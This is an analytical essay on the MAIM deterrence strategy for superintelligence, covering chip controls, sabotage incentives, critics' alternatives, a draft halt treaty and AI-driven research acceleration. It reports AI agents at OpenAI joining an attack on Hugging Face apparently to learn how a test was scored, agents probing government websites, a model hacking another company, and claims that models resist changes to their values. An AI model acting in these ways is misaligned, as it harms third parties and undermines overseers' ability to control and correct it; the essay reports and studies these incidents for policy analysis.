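The third layer, AI security, applies while people are using the model. The Center for AI Safety compares it to the checks that DNA synthesis companies make on orders to stop people from buying the genes of a dangerous virus. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate software to detect them, and may ask customers to identify themselves before using sensitive functions. Hendrycks and colleagues think that such safeguards can be made significantly resistant to manipulation. Mowshowitz was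 unconvinced, because every system he knew of could be tricked into answering dangerous requests unless its developer restricted it so much that it lost most of its everyday usefulness.

If the second layer fails, so does the third, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Chip controls wouldn't help much either. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy may take only a handful, so a terrorist group with stolen weights could rent or buy enough. Chip controls mainly restrict those who want to train advanced models or run them on a large scale, most of whom work for companies and governments.

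### Where nonproliferation gets in the way of deterrence

Hendrycks prefers security that stops terrorists but not superpowers, which assumes that the gap between their hacking abilities will stay wide. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread around the world, disrupting British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A tool that only a superpower could develop had become available to anyone who could download it. A superpower that steals a model might guard it no better than the NSA guarded its tools, and AI that is good at hacking will let weaker groups attempt attacks that used to require an intelligence agency.

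This problem can be partly solved, because stealing a model and disabling a project are different tasks. Suppose a laboratory limits all outgoing traffic from its research cluster to a million bits a second. Copying 16 trillion bits through that connection would take 16 million seconds, or about six months. Theft would be extremely hard, but a rival could still disable the cluster fairly easily by attacking its power lines or cooling equipment. However, rivals also need to know what the cluster is doing, and strong protection against theft makes spying harder, so inspections would have to make up for some of the lost espionage.

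Chip controls cause a different conflict. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents them as a way to keep chips from rogue actors, but American export controls already restrict what China can buy, and China is the rival whose restraint the strategy most needs. Under the paper's own rule, a superpower should face limits on its intent, but export controls limit its capabilities. Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that talk of terrorists is a cover for holding their country back. They would then have little reason to help track chips, and their help matters because China makes its own AI chips and could sell them to anyone.

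Controls that work may make sabotage more tempting. A state that cannot catch up has more reason to fear its rival's project. It also has fewer datacentres for the victim to hit in return, which lowers *K*, the cost of carrying out the sabotage. The LessWrong critic expected controls to be easy to evade and to create a false sense of security. Controls that let some chips through could still stop smugglers from assembling a cluster of tens of thousands. This is another reason to expect controls to slow large projects more than small groups.

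If Washington wants both chip controls and Chinese cooperation, it could offer to relax some of the controls in return for cooperation. The two sides have common ground. Before the US–China summit in September 2026, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard published an editorial, *Guardrails for the machine age*, calling for joint early warning of AI-driven cyber and biological threats and for international limits on models that improve themselves. After the summit, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither the channel nor the dialogue requires a government to give up anything it is building.

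### How real each danger looked in 2026

The best experimental evidence on biological misuse comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and set them tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions without a teacher or a protocol.

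Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a difference well within chance. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and generally got further through the steps of each task. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

These results are reassuring about mid-2025 models, but less so than they first appear. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, a slight hindrance, to 2.62 times. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting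 up a laboratory, which would be hard for a terrorist. Its participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined group could easily get more.

One of the models was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had released it in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. On this evidence the precaution may have been early, but models have improved a great deal since, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with those of 2026. Developers' assessments have become more worrying. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named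 GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest on its scale. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. This restriction is an example of the third layer of nonproliferation, with the company deciding who counts as a legitimate user.

Loss of control has already led to incidents. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, an independent AI evaluator. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites that summer, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest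 Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). *Making AI safer is not impossible*, in Hindustan Times, calls the Hugging Face attack "no one-off", since systems from several laboratories have attacked third parties on their own initiative. An Anthropic model's hack of another company was less alarming because the model wrongly believed it was in a simulation, whereas OpenAI's model knew what it was doing.

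None of this was an attempt to seize power. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, compared the Hugging Face attack with a hypothetical AI takeover in lectures that Rob Wiblin introduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Christiano thought the attack followed almost the same course but differed greatly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He still put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

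The Hugging Face attack fits none of the three rows on loss of control in the strategy's table. Nobody released the agents on purpose, no recursion was under way, and the loss of control was too sudden to count as erosion. It was an accident at a well-funded American company, not an act by a terrorist group or a superpower bidding for dominance. Of the strategy's measures, the technical safeguards under AI security come closest to dealing with it. Threats from Beijing would not have prevented it, because no one in Washington or at OpenAI had decided to do anything that Beijing could have deterred.

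### Taking away one fear at a time

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a rival's strategic advantage and a rival's misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) as separate motives for sabotage, either of which could be enough. However, the two motives are reasons to sabotage different projects.

If everyone were certain that builders would keep control of the superintelligence they build, *q* in the inequality for sabotage would be 1 and the bracket would shrink to *D*, the harm of being dominated. China would still have a strong reason to stop an American project. Britain might have none, and might even prefer that its ally finish first. Only the threat of attack would give the American government a reason to hold back. A coalition of friendly states could build superintelligence together, and other states would need only to judge whether they trusted its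 members. Aschenbrenner's plan for an American lead would look much better, at least to the American government.

Now suppose that states fear only loss of control. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, holds something close to this view. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the result of developing smarter-than-human AI this decade would be an unprecedented catastrophe. It does not matter on this view whether the builder is friendly. A project in London is as dangerous as one in Shanghai, and the builder is among the victims. If *W* is what a builder would gain by keeping control, a project is worth its while only when

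$$qW > (1-q)L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{L}{W+L}.$$

If losing control is nine times as bad as success is good, the builder needs *q*, the chance of keeping control, to be above 90%. If control is impossible, *q* is zero and the builder gains nothing by finishing before a rival, because everyone suffers the same fate whoever finishes first. In that case, governments need good information about *q* far more than they need threats.

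They would still need some threats, because builders can be overconfident. A government that puts its chance of keeping control at 95% would go ahead, even if its neighbours put it at 50%. Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes was meant for that kind of case. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he assumes, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, that outsiders can monitor AI progress and interrupt it before anyone develops a smarter-than-human system.

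People who believe AI is dangerous do not always stop building it, either. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic kept developing AI, though its chief executive called for a slower pace. Its leaders may expect larger benefits than the thought experiment above allows for, or believe that others would build the same systems less carefully. The second reason depends on rivalry, which the thought experiment removed.

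Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the situation to two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides would do better by cooperating, but each has reason to cheat. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and a driver who swerves loses unless the other swerves too. Kluth thinks chicken is the closer match for AI because a crash could mean extinction. Chicken still has a winner if only one driver swerves, so it describes a world in which each side fears both losing to its rival and extinction. If nobody can control superintelligence, though, a driver who goes straight crashes whatever the other one does.

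The strategy would change less if there were no threat from terrorists. Superpowers would still want few competitors at the frontier, because that makes a standoff easier to manage. But chip controls would lose the purpose that states can most easily share, which is keeping chips from terrorists, and China would have even more reason to see the controls as only an attempt to slow it down.

### More listeners, a less definite message

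Combining these fears helps the strategy appeal to people who agree about very little else. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about some humans using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. An argument about loss of control alone would not persuade him, but he could accept one about a state that wants to dominate the world. The reverse is true of MIRI, which worries more about loss of control. Both parties in Congress also listen to arguments about rivalry with China, but they might not listen to a warning about extinction.

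The strategy's proponents have used this advantage. In a Time op-ed, they told general readers that MAIM is designed to "maintain strategic advantage". Krovi, at the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, recommended the strategy to policymakers as a way to ensure American leadership. Once people are listening, proponents can also raise the fear of losing control of AI, even where readers might not expect it. Hendrycks told The Washington Times (2025), a conservative newspaper, that models resist changes to their values more strongly as they get larger.

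Not every account of MAIM mentions both the danger from a rival state and the danger of losing control of AI. The Lawfare host did, introducing MAIM as a response to "unilateral domination or catastrophic loss of control". But Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the forecast as great powers fearing for their security and survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), by the deterrence scholar Erica Lonergan, similarly begins with a great-power rival and a disarming preventive strike. Even Hendrycks and Khoja open their defence of the idea with a rival's "insurmountable geopolitical advantage". A few summaries can't show what most readers remember, but the danger from a rival does seem easier to pass on than the danger of losing control, and only the second gives a government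 reason to doubt its own project.

People can also draw opposite lessons from the paper. In September 2026, after Donald Trump told a reporter that "whoever wins AI wins", the progressive American outlet Common Dreams cited it against him. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) describes the paper as finding that a race would destabilise the world. That is a fair account, but the op-ed's talk of strategic advantage would also have fit Trump's answer.

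The loss of clarity matters most for the word "destabilising", which is supposed to identify the projects that will provoke an attack. The LessWrong critic called this trigger subjective, and the two fears make it more so. A government could reassure rivals who fear domination by giving them a share in the project and its benefits. Sharing does not help if rivals fear loss of control, and they should then want the recursion to stop until someone can show that it is safe. If the United States invited China to join a fast, poorly supervised recursion as an equal partner, it would remove only the first reason for sabotage, and Chinese planners would have to decide whether their threat had been about domination or loss of control.

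## What critics would do instead: restraint, resilience or an agreed halt

Critics of MAIM disagree about whether to put the risk of war or the risk of losing control of AI first. Several security scholars, most of them at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, worry mainly about war between great powers. They want states to stop threatening each other's laboratories and to make themselves harder to hurt. Researchers at MIRI worry mainly about loss of control, and want governments to agree that nobody will build superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely. The MIRI researchers accept that such an agreement might need to be backed by force, which puts them closer to Hendrycks and colleagues on that point than the security scholars are.

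### Coercion or self-defence

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published RAND's objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* a week after the paper's release. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The state making the threat decides alone what its rival may build and when to attack, and the rival gives way out of fear, without necessarily getting anything in return. They also expected each side to watch the other with near paranoia, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

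Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is self-defence against a bid for total power. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as officials understand the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

The charge that MAIM is unilateral is harder to answer than the charge that it is coercive, because a threat can be both coercive and justified. A police officer who threatens to arrest a burglar is coercing him, but few people mind, because the officer acts under a law and a court can review the arrest. MAIM has no such law or court. The self-defence argument depends on the rival's project really being a bid for total power, and the frightened state judges that for itself. Beijing might see a bid for dominance in an automated research programme that the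 American company running it considers ordinary business.

Some of MAIM's demands are also more coercive than others. Telling a rival to admit inspectors, unlike telling it not to start a recursion, requires it to do something new. The American strategist Thomas Schelling called this compellence and thought it was usually harder than deterrence, partly because the target has to be seen to give in.

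### Mazarr's programme

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, later proposed an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, over a longer period than some of its advocates suggest, and reach some fields well before others. He doubts, for instance, that even a hugely intelligent system could directly master biology or strategic decision-making, because they involve so many interacting causes. A real breakthrough would still take years to exploit, because somebody has to validate the discovery or manufacture the product. If he is right, no government will ever face a single moment when it must strike or submit, and a doctrine designed for that moment risks war for very little benefit.

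He expects a series of serious but separate harms instead. Someone might engineer a pathogen, criminals might use AI to attack a power grid, or a model might do damage nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Missiles aimed at the other superpower's datacentres would not help with most of these.

Under this programme, the United States and China would first formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists with AI-designed viruses. The United States would also hold back in using new AI capabilities, so that it did not appear to want to subjugate anyone. Its intelligence agencies would learn as much as they could about AI abroad, including signs of misuse and loss of control, and the country would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind.

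Mazarr gives most weight to resilience. He would protect the AI industry from attack by hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending its sites. Society as a whole would also need far better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, and practice in carrying on when important systems fail. He thinks this approach is closer than MAIM to the logic that kept the nuclear peace, which relied on secure retaliation. In his view, MAIM reverses that logic by making the first strike part of the system.

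The earlier inequality for sabotage, *s t* [*qD* + (1 − *q*)*L*] > *K*, shows how much of the problem the programme could affect. Protected sites lower *s*, the chance that sabotage works, and a secure ability to retaliate raises *K*, its cost. If the two countries stay roughly level, *D*, the loss from being dominated, also falls. But *L*, the loss if nobody controls the system, hardly changes. Suppose *D* falls from 100 to 20 while *L* stays at 100. For a government that puts *q*, the builder's chance of keeping control, at 50%, the bracketed term falls from 100 to 60. If it puts *q* at 10%, the term falls only to 92, and the government is almost as frightened as before. Work on alignment would help by raising *q*, and Mazarr includes it under resilience but mentions it only in passing.

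He also calls the programme a tentative idea, and admits that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He accepts that a government might still attack if it wrongly expected a sudden breakthrough. He is reassured mainly because neither government seems to think this way so far. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

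Parts of the programme also work against each other, which Mazarr does not discuss. When both sides hide and disperse their datacentres, each finds it harder to learn what the other is doing. An effort to stay level can look from abroad like an effort to pull ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja would take heavy fortification as evidence of hostile intent. Mazarr could answer that a well-protected site threatens only a state that planned to attack it, but that is true only if the site is not running something dangerous to everyone.

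### Riding out a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also look to the Cold War for a model. The name recalls nuclear forces that could "ride out" an attack and respond afterwards, so their commanders did not have to launch at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller think it is dangerous to expect the first state to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that expectation drives an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as its rivals produce them.

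A country that can defend itself in time against a rival's AI advances does not have to lead in AI. If a rival's AI designed a new kind of drone swarm, the United States could manage with weaker AI, provided it fielded a defence before the swarm changed the military balance. It would then have less reason to race recklessly or attack the rival's laboratories, and the rival would gain less from its lead.

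The strategy is meant to help whichever course AI takes, so it does not depend on predicting when AGI will arrive. Frelinger and Mueller say it is not a plan for winning the race or for slowing it down. It therefore leaves the risk of losing control of AI largely to other policies.

Whether a country can withstand a rival's lead depends on how quickly it can develop defences compared with how quickly the rival produces new weapons. If a rival produces a new weapon every two years and a defence takes six months, the country is exposed for a quarter of the time. If the weapons come every three months and each defence takes a year, the country always faces about four weapons it has no defence against. Hendrycks and Khoja expect something like the second case. An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), similarly objects that surviving the transition might only postpone a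 country's irrelevance.

The reviewer also finds it inconsistent to doubt that spies could recognise that AGI is approaching while trusting them to spot dangerous uses of it. A reasonable answer is that a government can keep a new model inside a laboratory, but its armed forces have to build, test and deploy a weapon, which gives outsiders more to see.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) disputes the view that a country in an AI race should spend money on going faster instead of on resilience. He measures a country's success as its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that gains 10 units and loses 6 does worse than one that gains 7 and loses 1. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some complex technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators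 are.

All of this would still leave both superpowers free to race. In December 2025 RAND publicised a study that treats the race as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each country hurries because it fears the other will gain a decisive edge. But the two governments might decide that the risks of hurrying outweigh the benefits of being first. They would then have a reason to agree on limits, as MIRI wants them to.

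### A halt backed by force

Yudkowsky argued for an enforced halt in 2023, two years before MAIM was named. His article in *Time* called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. It also called for a ceiling on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. He wanted governments to avoid presenting the issue as a conflict between national interests, because he thought everyone would live or die together. His plan included a willingness to bomb a rogue datacentre.

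David Abecassis applied similar thinking to MAIM for MIRI in April 2025, using tests of successful deterrence drawn partly from Mazarr's work. He agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states cannot be expected to accept unrestricted AI development. But he thinks a red line at recursion comes too late, and would draw it at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres. This would change the purpose of the threat. MAIM is meant to let states enjoy advanced AI as long as they avoid a destabilising project, whereas Abecassis wants to prevent them from developing advanced AI at all for now, and accepts that this would delay some of its benefits. He also sees promise in adding inducements to the threats, including credible assurances that states would share the benefits.

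A month later, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, compared four possible regimes in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Their "Threat of Sabotage" regime resembles the world MAIM describes, while "Light-Touch" and the "US National Project" roughly match the hands-off and monopoly strategies that Hendrycks and colleagues reject. Barnett and Scher prefer "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work and later halt it, possibly for decades. They rated the risks of each regime as follows, where "bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something like a permanent dictatorship.

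| Regime | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher rate Threat of Sabotage better than a national project on two of the four risks and worse on none. They rate it worse than the halt on loss of control and much worse on war. These ratings are their own judgements, and the low risk of war under a halt seems to assume that the great powers have accepted it. They list difficulty of implementation as a drawback, but the risk ratings don't include it. If China or the United States rejected the halt and the other tried to enforce it, the result could be as dangerous as Threat of Sabotage.

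The Off Switch might appeal to governments that do not want a halt yet. They would only have to agree that humanity should be able to stop if it decides to, which Barnett and Scher think should be uncontroversial.

### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written to show what a halt would involve. The treaty has 15 articles, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains one by one. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. The two founders would sit on an executive council that decides unanimously. A technical body would track chips, supervise datacentres and update the treaty's limits.

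The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers would need approval and monitoring for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and no run could exceed 10²⁴. They also could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over ten times the 10²⁴ limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

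Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, so 16 running at half speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such clusters working together could do it in about two weeks. Someone trying to cheat would therefore want to train one model across many small, hidden sites, and the draft restricts research into how to do so. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that would greatly reduce the computing power needed, but it does not restrict narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

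Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty has many disadvantages. It would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspectors might leak secrets. Some authoritarian governments might gain power, although Scher and colleagues think this risk is smaller than on the present course. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. Scher had also acknowledged in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, how hard it is to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

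The most immediate obstacle is political. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in a version of the paper published under the same title in July, still wrote that the will to adopt such an agreement did not exist. But support for some kind of ban is fairly broad. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, noted in Persuasion in June 2026 that advocates of a ban included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Support for a general prohibition from opposite sides of American politics does not mean that two governments are close to accepting inspectors in each other's datacentres.

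### How a treaty strike would differ from a maiming attack

A state could bomb a datacentre under either MAIM or the draft treaty. Under the treaty, though, members would have accepted the limit on AI development in advance. Article XII provides for milder measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and a member could use force only in an emergency or after trying the alternatives. It would have to limit harm to others, explain its actions publicly and stop once the dangerous work stopped. The executive council would then review whether the attack had been necessary, proportionate and properly aimed.

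Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a similar draft on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article XII bars an attacker from using the danger from AI as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime, and the other members promise not to retaliate against a strike that follows the rules. Much of the danger in MAIM comes from how the victim responds. A government that has already agreed that such a strike is legitimate has less reason to treat it as the start of a war, though it might break its promise once it is attacked.

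Countries that never sign have made no such promise, and both drafts allow action against them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would also deny them any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. For those countries, the halt would not be unilateral, but it would be just as coercive as MAIM.

Another problem with MIRI's draft is that the council, whose first members are the United States and China, has to be unanimous. If one attacked the other's datacentres, either could presumably block a finding against itself. In that case, the most dangerous one, each government would have to rely on its own judgement and weapons, much as it would under MAIM.

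The treaty's limits also apply much earlier than a red line at recursion, which gives governments more time to investigate a violation, argue about it and try sanctions. But the earlier the limit, the less dangerous any single violation is likely to be, and the harder an airstrike is to justify. A company that trains a translation model slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP has broken the rule without endangering humanity. Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty therefore presumes that unauthorised work beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence. This presumption makes enforcement simpler, but it could also make an attack on a fairly harmless project look lawful.

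MAIM and the treaty also give governments different reasons to act. Under MAIM, a government may object to superintelligence only because a rival is building it. The same article defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, so members would be agreeing that it is dangerous even in their own hands. A government that believes this has a reason to obey even when cheating would go undetected. Scher and colleagues also hope to attract governments with other motives, such as preventing war or mass unemployment. But a member that fears only its rival's victory will be tempted to cheat once it thinks it could win and keep control.

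Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, thinks any treaty would be vulnerable to the temptation to cheat because the possible gain is so large. He suggests a public agreement that anyone who cheats should lose more than they gain. A future superintelligence that had learned human ideas of fairness might then refuse to reward people who had broken a treaty to build it. That prospect would not deter a government that expected its system to obey it, and Manheim concedes that the agreement would not be enough to ensure safety.

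Some supporters of a ban say little about force. Miotti's proposal in Persuasion lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as possible responses to a violator, and does not mention strikes. Leaving out strikes would make the ban easier to defend in public. The listed measures might work well against a country that still has to import its chips, but they would be less effective against one that already has enough.

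### Whether threats could lead to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja think governments can pursue both MAIM and an agreement. They describe MAIM's tools as "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". They argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations, and that states will not hurry to build the necessary verification systems without a strong reason. Mutual threats would give them that reason and later help enforce whatever they agreed.

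Abecassis finds part of this circular. A state is supposed to demand inspections by threatening attack, but it cannot threaten credibly until it knows that its rival has crossed a red line, and it needs inspections to know that. The only way out he sees is to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which he compares to blackmail. The problem is less severe if the first demands concern things that a state can already observe, such as large datacentres and chip shipments. Abecassis's earlier red lines are of this kind, so his version of deterrence would be an easier starting point for an agreement than the original.

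Hendrycks and Khoja prefer Iran to the Cold War as a parallel, and Iran's history gives them some support. Years of sabotage, sanctions and Israeli threats preceded the nuclear deal of 2015, in which Iran accepted strict limits and inspections. The threats may have helped to secure the deal, but Iran also received relief from sanctions. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. If governments react similarly over AI, MAIM would become less likely to produce an agreement each time somebody carried out a threat.

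MIRI suggests starting with reassurance. The United States and China would track chips within their own borders, share some information and jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would adopt binding limits only after jointly testing ways to verify them. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps. Mazarr could support most of these steps too, since they fit his programme of restraint and awareness.

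This route needs political will, which MIRI thinks might come suddenly from an alarming accident, public pressure or a better understanding among policymakers, none of which requires anyone to threaten sabotage. Still, Barnett and Scher think a move from mutual sabotage to an Off Switch is worth studying, and suggest that credible promises of non-aggression or shared benefits might bring it about. Shared benefits would fit easily with Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, but a promise of non-aggression would be harder to reconcile with MAIM because the threat of attack is supposed to make the agreement enforceable.

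## Would superintelligence give one state a decisive advantage?

MAIM assumes that a rival would lose almost everything if another state built a superintelligence and kept control of it. This loss, *D* in the inequality for sabotage, is enormous only if four claims hold. An intelligence recursion must produce a large jump in ability, the jump must last longer than rivals need to catch up, the builder must quickly turn the new ability into usable weapons, and those weapons must defeat nuclear deterrents. An official who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about 24%. A government might still act on a 24% chance if its survival were at stake, but it would hesitate much longer before attacking a nuclear power than if it were certain of all four claims.

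### How large a jump

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, which they think is roughly how fast today's AIs work. Running 10,000 copies would then provide as much work as a million human researchers. They write that even a tenfold speed-up would condense a decade of AI development into a year, and they do not claim that progress would be a million times faster.

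A tenfold speedup is a cautious estimate for so much extra labour. If the world has 1,000 human researchers of this quality, the copies multiply the workforce by about 1,000. Progress would then be ten times as fast even if its speed grew only with the cube root of the workforce, which allows for plenty of duplicated work and time spent waiting for experiments to finish. The bolder assumption is that an AI can do the whole job, including deciding which ideas are worth trying.

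A decade of AI progress also normally includes a decade of new chips, and recursive self-improvement would speed up ideas long before it sped up chip factories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that the same result takes a third of the computing power. It also cites growth of four to five times a year in the computing power used for training. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 13.5 in an ordinary year. If ideas came ten times as fast and chips at the usual rate, effective computing power would grow by a factor of 3¹⁰ × 4.5, or about 266,000, in a year. That growth would ordinarily take 4.8 years, so what is described as a decade of progress in a year may be closer to five years of progress. That is still a lot, since ChatGPT did not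 exist five years before late 2026.

A recursion might also sustain itself, as better algorithms produce better AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, worked out when this loop could keep accelerating without extra people or chips. They multiply the return on research effort, the effect of AI ability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI ability. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, AI still helps, but progress slows once companies stop adding people and chips.

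They put the return on research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, and on that scale the effect of better algorithms is about 6.5. The effect of AI ability on research, *x*, is the hardest to measure, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

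$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x > 0.15.$$

Each additional ECI point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6. On this evidence, the loop was not yet sustaining itself, though they think it has been getting stronger.

The estimate depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and companies have published almost nothing about what they spend on AI labour. METR, where two of the economists work, calls the calibration "very loose" in a note on the paper (METR 2026). It also discusses several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early, but finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

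One of these bottlenecks arises when AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training a model. If two processes each take half the computing power, and AI makes one of them need 100 times less, the total falls only from 100 units to 50.5. Efficiency roughly doubles, then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research agents to robots picking apples, and note that several prominent observers think the agents reach only the low-hanging fruit. If those observers are right, recursive self-improvement could begin with impressive gains but soon run out of easy improvements.

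The companies' own figures show rapid change. Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day. An OpenAI chart discussed by the software developer Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents there rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. But lines of code and spending measure activity rather than discoveries, and humans were still directing the work, so AI was not yet recursively improving itself.

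METR ran an outside test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reported that people had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated that a further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, though it considered this figure very uncertain. It gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000. They made only small contributions, though more recent models may do better.

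The overall trend does not show a runaway loop yet either. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the ECI, found that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The earlier kind of model, which did not reason step by step before answering, had improved by 6 points a year. Step-by-step reasoning therefore more than doubled the pace, but the growing use of coding agents has not visibly increased it further.

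### Whether the lead would last

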